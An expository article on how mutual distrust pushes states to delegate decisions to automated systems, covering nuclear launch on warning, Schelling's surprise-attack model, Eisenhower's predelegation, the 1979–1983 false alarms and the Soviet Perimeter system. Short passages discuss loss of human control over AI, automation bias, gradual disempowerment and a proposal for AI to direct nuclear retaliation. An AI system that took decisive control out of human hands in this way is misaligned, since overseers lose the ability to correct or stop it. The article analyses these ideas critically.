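# How mutual distrust leads people to hand control to automated systems

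## What it means to hand over control, and why distrust encourages it

Delegating control means giving a person, an organisation or a machine the power to make a decision that the delegator used to make. Governments, armies and companies do this constantly, mostly without incident. When two sides distrust each other, each thinks the other may attack, cheat or overtake it, and knows that the other thinks the same. This fear may lead them to hand decisions to automated systems sooner, or more completely, than they would for convenience alone.

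Missile warning is one example. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) sets out the American timeline for an attack by intercontinental missile. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket about one minute after launch. By minute four, officers at the warning centres must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff call the president, who hears the options at about minute ten. The warheads explode at about minute thirty. An officer therefore has about three minutes to tell an attack from a fault, and may have to judge a computer's alarm to be false, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

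In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would take over much of this kind of work. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a system that merges radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and issues alerts with confidence scores. Results should appear on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The request leaves open who acts on an alert, since the output should serve "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows".

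That is still some way from a machine that launches missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that present warning systems detect and track objects semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the result. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judges that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed automating nuclear launches in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019). The president would approve a set of responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, pick the response that fits it and direct the forces.

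### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers usually describe a person's place in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image to early drawings of remotely supervised machines, in which sensors send data to a controller, the controller drives the moving parts, and a human can join the circuit to monitor or reprogram it. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can only intervene to stop one, and a human out of the loop can do neither once the system is running.

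The Pentagon's definitions for weapons are close to these but not identical. The directive quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator." Operators of a supervised weapon can monitor an engagement and halt it. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. The primer's 2020 edition includes "fire and forget" munitions in this category, so a missile that nobody guides after launch still qualifies because a human chose its target beforehand. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

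Predelegation also moves the human choice earlier. A leader authorises subordinates in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances without a fresh order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* describes such an arrangement in the Soviet Union, in which a few junior duty officers deep underground would decide on retaliation if data showed that an American strike had wiped out the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin would give that role to software. In both versions, leaders make their decision before the attack, without knowing what it will look like.

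### Four pressures

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, and the other side responds in kind. This explains how two sides can both hand control to automated systems without either wanting a war. Suppose a state automates part of its warning system so that it can answer an attack in time. Its rival now faces forces that can fire sooner and leave less time to correct a mistake, so it has a reason to hurry its own procedures. Wright and Fetter expect a similar effect from orbital weapons, because a country that fears a strike with very short warning may shorten its own decision-making in a crisis, which they consider destabilising.

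Four pressures favour handing a decision to a machine. The most familiar is speed, because the rival may strike before people can decide. Lowther and McGiffin point out that Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. They quote an engineer who estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six minutes. Missile defence can allow even less time. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile while its engines still burn. The defender first has a usable aiming solution about 45 seconds after launch. Firing at once leaves no time for a decision, and waiting until 75 seconds after launch leaves 30 seconds.

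Short flight times do not by themselves require automation, because a state with a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can wait. Lowther and McGiffin list mobile missiles and other survivable forces as an alternative to the automated system they propose. The pressure to act quickly therefore depends a good deal on which forces a government has chosen to build. Wright and Fetter calculate that a recognised orbital attack would cut the time between the president's first notice and the explosions from about twenty minutes to ten, which they conclude would still be enough to order a response. They worry more about warheads disguised as satellites, which might give only a few minutes' warning, but their remedy is to make sure that such an attack could not succeed.

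Another motive is commitment, which means giving up a later choice so that others believe a threat or promise. Once enemy warheads have landed, retaliation cannot undo the deaths, and an enemy might gamble that a surviving leader would refuse to order it. A machine would not have that reluctance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. For this to work, the enemy must know about the machine, and the owner must be unable, or visibly unlikely, to switch it off. These conditions make it possible to tell commitment from speed in practice. The Soviets kept their underground duty officers secret, which is why the Council on Foreign Relations piece concludes that the plan served to guarantee retaliation rather than to deter.

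Parity is the pressure to automate because a rival is automating, or may be. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for artificial intelligence, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes war as an effort to shorten one's own cycle of observing, deciding and acting while slowing the enemy's. Relative speed matters in such a contest, so a side that doesn't get faster falls behind a rival that does. A side that believes its rival is automating feels this pressure even if the belief is wrong. People who make the parity argument also tend to have a low opinion of the other side's scruples. Lowther and McGiffin write that Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans, and warn that arms control becomes untenable if even one nuclear power stays out of it.

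Under arbitration, neither side trusts the other to decide, so both accept a machine's decision. For example, two states might agree to let a network of sensors determine which of them has broken a ceasefire. Arbitration gives the two sides a reason to share a machine, whereas speed, commitment and parity give each side a reason to build its own. But the two sides still distrust each other, so each needs to be sure that the other did not write the rules in its own favour or tamper with the data. If they could agree on inspectors to check this, they might have been able to agree on a human judge.

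Leaders may also hand over control because they doubt that their own officers will obey or that an order will get through. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, are the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Planners expect an attack to reduce them from what Lowther and McGiffin call a "thick line" of channels to a "thin line". Wright and Fetter estimate that five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, might be enough for an attempt to kill the American leadership and destroy its main command posts. For conventional weapons, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the interest in autonomy partly by the expectation that autonomous weapons can work where an enemy has cut or degraded communications. Predelegation can solve a broken link only if the leader trusts the officer who receives the authority, so a leader who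 trusts neither the link nor the officer has a stronger reason to prefer a machine.

Real proposals mix these motives. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case by asking whether American systems would let a president make "a timely and accurate decision to retaliate", and answered that nobody knows. Their doubt is about both speed and communications.

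### Formal and effective control

Defence ministries often respond to worries about automation by promising that a human will decide. This promise can refer to either formal or effective control. A person has formal control when the rules require their signature or keystroke. To have effective control, the person must also have the time to consider the decision, the information to judge it and the freedom to refuse.

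*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes how people can stay in a process without really controlling it. They may have to move too fast, be unable to see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, stresses that this bias can persist even when contrary evidence is in front of the user.

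*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describes how control could pass to a machine in a fast war without anyone ordering the transfer. It starts from the usual decision-support system, software that recommends assessments, options or targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. More sensors and drones produce more decisions per hour, and the operator, who cannot slow the pace, falls behind. The operator then improvises, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the software, or changing its settings so that fewer cases need approval. Bundling alone moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, even though the official description stays the same. Hill and Gerras call the result an "illusion of human control". Their account is a forecast and rests largely on the psychology of overload.

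Bad information, as well as lack of time, can weaken human control. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, discusses a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. Humans had made every formal decision and were able to stop, but for a time they were relying on a false report. How the analyst used the software remains unclear, so the case is better evidence about bad information than about any particular system. It helps explain why the Arms Control Association, in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for operational safeguards to make human launch authority meaningful.

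Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that make important decisions. It can be partial or complete. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that one must always ask who has it and at what level. A general may lose control of individual targeting decisions but keep control of the campaign, or the reverse. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment holds that people could lose influence over society through many small delegations to AI, without a sudden takeover.

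### Why delegation is normal, and often safer

Many people who work with automated systems think the emphasis on human control is misplaced. Kahn points out that people don't routinely demand human control over every tool. Early pilots had to work continuously to keep an aircraft stable. Hydraulics and then the autopilot took over much of that labour, and the pilot became a supervisor. When a catapult launches a US Navy F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the climb angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" while watching closely, though they are still responsible for the aircraft throughout.

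Adding a person to a good machine can even worsen its performance. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI outperformed the humans and raised it when the AI did not. In missile warning, the case for automation is partly that it could prevent accidental wars. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi describes software that could recognise a faulty sensor or rule out an object whose speed, shape and altitude do not fit a missile. Hawkins adds that soldiers who distrust every machine will leave useful ones unused. Hill and Gerras, who go furthest, think that machines with the power to make lethal decisions are probably inevitable, and that one designed to weigh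 the risk to human life might choose more compassionately than a person working from its recommendations.

These arguments are good, and they show that not every delegation is a loss, but it is less certain how far they apply to decisions made under threat. People came to accept the autopilot through repeated use, in conditions that engineers could measure. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that people in industry likewise expect to begin with a human in the loop and reduce that oversight as their confidence grows. One interviewee spoke of the energy business being able to "incrementally release the human". But Lowther and McGiffin concede that "in nuclear conflict there is no iterative learning process". An opponent may also study the warning system and disguise a warhead as a satellite to exploit the system's assumptions. And where a rival sets the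 pace, the timing of the handover depends on what the rival seems to be doing, whether or not the machine is ready.

Delegations as different as a launch order and a stock trade can be compared by asking four questions: what people delegated (detecting an event, making a recommendation, or taking the action itself), what pressure led them to do it, what resulted, and whether they could reverse it. Control that people can formally take back is often hard to take back in practice. A pilot can easily disconnect an autopilot in flight. A government that has come to rely on a machine's speed may also be able to switch it off, but while the machine is off, the government is exposed to the attack it feared, and it may no longer have enough trained people to do the work by hand.

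## Launch on warning and the fear of surprise attack

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. A person still gives the order, but has only minutes to do so and must rely on the sensors. Governments have considered the practice because they feared that a surprise attack would destroy their missiles on the ground. In the best-known analysis of this fear, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other".

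### Schelling's model

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and each further guess seems to add a reason to fire first.

To check by calculation whether this spiral would occur, Schelling gave each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being attacked while waiting is worth −h. Since h is less than 1, both sides prefer peace. Schelling then gave each side a chance P of attacking anyway, because it is irrational, makes a mistake or secretly prefers war. Each side knows both chances.

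If the rival attacks with probability P, a side that attacks gains an average of (1 − P)h, because it gains h if the rival waits and nothing if the rival attacks too. A side that waits gains an average of (1 − P) − Ph. The Ph terms cancel, so attacking is better when P is greater than 1 − h. In Schelling's example h is 0.5, so peace holds if each side's chance of an irrational attack is 0.2 and collapses if it is 0.8.

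Below the limit, the spiral of fears adds nothing to the risk of war, which stays at the chances the model began with, because neither side has a reason to attack and each can see that the other has none. If one side's chance of irrational attack is even slightly over the limit, the other attacks in self-defence, the first side foresees this and attacks as well, and war becomes certain. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn. Two sides that prefer peace can therefore reason their way into war, but only if at least one side's chance of irrational attack is over the limit to begin with. The result depends on both chances being public knowledge. Real governments have to guess at them, and a government that guesses too high may attack a rival that was never over the limit.

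The spiral returns if fear makes a side more likely to attack by mistake. A frightened householder's finger tightens on the trigger, which frightens the burglar. Schelling found that warning systems can produce a similar effect even when both sides act rationally. A warning system can miss an attack by taking a plane for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by taking a seagull for a plane. For a given amount of spending, reducing one error increases the other. A government that starts to think an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and acts on weaker evidence too.

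Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react. Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake and adds to that 1% half of the other side's current chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead, both settle at 10%, and if each adds the other's full chance, the risk keeps growing.

Even when the process settles, both sides are worse off than if both had held back. Schelling showed that if two equally trustworthy rivals had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none. But an agreement to be slower to launch on a warning is hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot check how long the other side's officers will wait to confirm an attack.

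### A worked example

A simpler version shows how much the vulnerability of weapons matters. Its figures are invented, and its scale differs slightly from Schelling's because being struck first counts as 0.

| Outcome for one side | Schelling's value | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 1 | 1 |
| It strikes an unprepared rival | h | w |
| Both strike | 0 | v |
| The rival strikes first | −h | 0 |

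Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is worth 1 if no attack comes and 0 if one does, so its expected value is 1 − p. Striking is worth w if the enemy was not about to attack and v if it was, so its expected value is (1 − p)w + pv. Striking is better when p is greater than (1 − w)/(1 − w + v).

If w is 0.8 and v is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. On these numbers, a government that would much rather have peace should still start a war if it believes an attack is at least 40% likely. The value v measures how much a side gains by firing its weapons before the enemy's arrive. It gains little if its weapons are in strong shelters or in submarines at sea, because most of them would survive an attack. Reducing v to 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Protecting the rival's weapons also helps, because a surprise attack on them then achieves less. If this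 lowers w to 0.5 while v stays at 0.05, the threshold rises to about 91%.

### What distrust does to an alarm

The chance p that an alarm means a real attack depends on the warning system and on how likely people thought an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. In ten million nights there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would mean a real attack.

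Now suppose that relations are so bad that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100. In 100,000 nights there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise only 99 false alarms, so an alarm from the same system would now be correct about 91% of the time. Officers who believe that the chance is 1 in 100 will draw the same conclusion, even if their belief is wrong.

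In the first case an officer should wait, and in the second the alarm passes both the 40% and the 80% thresholds. An alarm justifies a strike once the suspected chance of attack reaches about 1 in 1,500 for vulnerable forces, or about 1 in 250 for protected ones. A government with protected forces can therefore be about six times as suspicious before a single alarm would justify a strike.

A second, independent sensor helps even more. If it is as good as the first and stays silent, the 91% falls to about 9%. But two screens showing data from the same faulty computer count as one sensor, no matter how many people watch them.

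### Eisenhower's predelegation

In the 1950s American leaders also worried that a surprise attack would leave nobody with authority able to respond. On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved predelegation, authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Officials took more than two years to turn this into detailed instructions (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The instructions went to a few senior officers, including the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

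The permission was widest for air and sea defence. According to records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter" than striking targets near civilians. In other cases a commander first had to make every effort to reach the president, as long as doing so did not endanger the survival of the command. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States and the president was out of reach, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If Soviet forces attacked only American troops abroad, commanders could strike those forces but not the Soviet Union itself.

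Strategic Air Command's instructions did not permit launch on warning. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies when a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and officers have authenticated it by procedures that the president approved. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president at once.

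Eisenhower feared that an officer might assume this power "through accident or misinformation", and he repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions. He said giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Burr shows that some risk remained, because the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. A sudden Soviet tank offensive in Germany could have allowed the American commander there to use nuclear weapons first.

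Eisenhower made the arrangement because he wanted a fast response and feared that communications would fail. He can't have meant it as a public commitment, since he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The permission also lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. It was therefore easy to withdraw in principle, but Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both kept it.

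### How launch on warning entered the war plan

Officials were already discussing launch on warning while Eisenhower revised these instructions. National Security Archive (2019) traces the idea through declassified papers. In June 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told Eisenhower that infrared sensors might give enough warning to fire missiles before the enemy could destroy them. A group of National Security Council planners objected at once that a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, can't be recalled, and considered it essential not to launch one on a false warning. Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, asked why NATO needed missiles that could react within minutes if it was also building them to survive an attack.

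The United States acquired the equipment for launch on warning in the early 1960s. A chain of radars gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force began to deploy the Minuteman missile, and the service's civilian head told President Kennedy that the first twenty would eventually be able to leave their silos within thirty seconds. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed launching them on warning. A witness recalled him angrily telling an Air Force general that the United States would never do so, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minutemen to make sure enough survived an attack.

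In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command considered what would happen if Soviet submarines exploded warheads above its missile silos to prevent a launch. They decided that launching on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", and expected objections to weaken as technology improved. The White House still objected strongly the following year. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst there, wrote that half of the initial reports from one long-range radar system were false. He also explained that some people found the idea workable because a new warning satellite might produce only one false alarm a year.

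Satellites that entered service in the early 1970s could give nearly thirty minutes' warning of a missile attack from Soviet territory. American officials also feared that more accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but thought this vulnerability might force the country to adopt it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later became a leading critic of the practice, recalled rehearsing it a hundred times. Crews were thus training for it years before it became a formal option in the war plan.

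Deterrence became the main argument for launch on warning. If Soviet leaders thought the American silos might be empty when their warheads arrived, they would have less reason to attack. At a meeting in 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning accident-prone. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted Soviet leaders to remain unsure whether the United States would do it. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". This was a weak form of commitment, because the president could still decide not to launch and deterrence relied only on Soviet uncertainty about that decision.

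A Pentagon study in 1978 accepted that an option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as a way of preserving the missile force. It argued that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate but should not have to. Harold Brown, the defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, nevertheless supported the option as a temporary measure. On 1 October 1979 an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack entered the American nuclear war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" as a launch after warning and before the first impact, so the term meant the same as launch on warning.

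Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, argued that Brown should remove it. Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. The planned targets were also poor, since many were Soviet silos that would already be empty. Odom's advice probably went no further than Brzezinski.

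It was also unclear whether the plan would work. A 1981 report examined a submarine missile attack on the command system when American forces were fully alert. It found that there would be 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and that no combination of equipment and procedures would make this possible. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning told the armed forces not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but also to leave Soviet planners uncertain about it. In the 1980s planners added bombers and submarines to the option. George W. Bush criticised the high alert as a candidate and Barack Obama did so as president, but neither ended it.

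Under launch on warning, presidents formally kept control but had less of it in practice, because they would largely have to accept the reports of the warning system and its operators.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. By 1980 there were several real alarms to study. Most began at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, which collected warning data in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

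At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the new launch option took effect, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Odom about one of these alarms. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that day that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had actually detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

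The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far larger. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The computers sent the simulated attack on to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused for lack of money.

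According to Brown's account, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski for the president in *NORAD False Alarm*, within sixty seconds staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a mass attack. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches, though both were working. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Low tension may have helped, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes some scepticism from the start.

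Sources disagree about how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's account is closer to the event, but he had a reason to be reassuring. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and received a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

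*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screen also showed submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there held a conference with the other command posts and then called a more senior conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

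The officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had received different figures. The engineers traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

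On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews again started their engines, but officers did not call the senior conference this time. Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected 46-cent chip fail again in tests.

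Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that on one of these nights Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with news of an attack that grew to 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour fits and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced the figure 2,200.

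Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. Their figures partly support this. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or almost two a week. Four went on to the senior level, and none reached the level that would have included the president. Officers who deal with a false threat every few days learn to expect one, but this could also lead them to dismiss a real attack. The senators asked whether the controllers would have recognised an attack if stray data had come just before it.

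Others were less satisfied. In its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. Its auditors testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape because this spared them examining how they had designed the system. He also thought the result might have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis.

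After June 1980, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with those from the sensors before alerting the crews, which in Schelling's terms meant requiring stronger evidence.

### VRYAN and the alarm of 26 September 1983

Soviet suspicion was already high before the most famous false alarm. In a secret 1981 speech, KGB head Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" (National Security Archive, 2018). The resulting programme became known as VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing for war, such as lights burning late in ministries or unusual blood drives. A computer model in Moscow used many kinds of data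 to estimate the risk of an American first strike.

The weakness lay in how the data were chosen. Moscow had asked for signs of an attack, so officers sent them, sometimes without believing them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how such reports confirmed Moscow's fears. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are twenty signs, and that each has a 60% chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. In an ordinary week, eight appear and twelve do not. Taken together, these results should reduce the estimated odds of an attack to about a fifth of what they were. If officers report only the eight signs that appeared, the estimated odds instead rise about 26-fold. A computer cannot correct for this unless somebody also records the signs that were absent.

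Soviet-American relations were very bad by September 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite warning system at a bunker south of Moscow reported that a missile had left an American base. It then reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Some minutes passed, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view and looked like a rocket's flame.

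Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had also detected nothing, but this was a weaker check than the American officers had in 1979 and 1980, when both radars and satellites contradicted a faulty computer. In 1983 the error was in the satellite, and the radars could not detect a missile until it had come over the horizon, so for several minutes the lack of a radar detection was not evidence either way. Petrov had to decide largely from his idea of what an American attack would look like.

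The evidence does not establish the common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to report to superiors, who could have waited for radar data and would have needed a decision from the political leadership. It is also uncertain whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, has argued that it did not, while Blair believed that the practice became central to Soviet strategy as the country's warning systems improved. The National Security Archive considers Soviet strategy largely undocumented.

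The danger was still real. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at the arsenal's peak the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his report would have reached leaders whom VRYAN had made more likely to believe it. He removed a serious risk when it was easiest to remove, but nobody can show that war would have followed if he had decided otherwise.

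Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The documents published in 2018 show that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that the autumn's exercises might be cover for a real attack. Some Soviet aircraft went on heightened alert. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) disputes that this brought the world close to war. In a 1984 estimate it cites, American intelligence analysts reasoned that a leadership expecting an attack would have alerted far more than selected air units. The limited alert is good evidence that Moscow did not think an attack was imminent, although some leaders may still have been afraid.

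### Forces that can wait

Schelling's remedy was to make weapons secure enough to survive an attack, so that neither side needs to hurry. He compared the two sides to gunfighters in a Western. Each has a reason to draw first if whoever does so survives, but not if both are sure to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim. Likewise, a government with secure weapons can investigate an alarm before acting on it.

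Under a low limit on both sides' missiles, a modest amount of cheating could make a first strike possible. Schelling considered a side that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, when each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. If that side has 200 missiles, its enemy needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling also thought that a rich country might sensibly pay to improve its rival's warning system, because the rival's false alarms would hurt both countries.

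The American record suggests that protecting the weapons may not be enough to remove the pressure to launch on warning. By 1979 the United States had missile submarines that the Soviet Union could not easily find, but it still added launch under attack to its war plan. Its planners did not want to lose the Minutemen, and they hoped that uncertainty about an early launch would deter an attack. Another difficulty, described in the 1981 report, is that submarines can wait for weeks but need an order to fire, and the people and communications that would send it might not survive the first few minutes. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead, offered a government that feared this an alternative to launching on warning.

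## The Soviet Perimeter system and proposals to copy it

Perimeter is a Soviet, and now Russian, system for sending launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Many Western writers call it the Dead Hand. That name better fits a fully automatic version that Soviet engineers designed but that, according to the best evidence, the armed forces never used.

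### Why Soviet planners feared decapitation

In the late 1960s Soviet missile designers argued over what the country's missiles were for, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig explains that this strategy did not require most weapons to survive. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected to lose about 85% of their mobile launchers and to destroy 80 American targets with the rest. But the strategy did require that somebody survive to give the order to retaliate, and that the order reach the missiles.

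As a safeguard, Soviet launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for the order. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with an asteroid. But the more firmly they reserved the decision for a few people in Moscow, the more an enemy could gain by killing those people in what planners call a decapitation attack.

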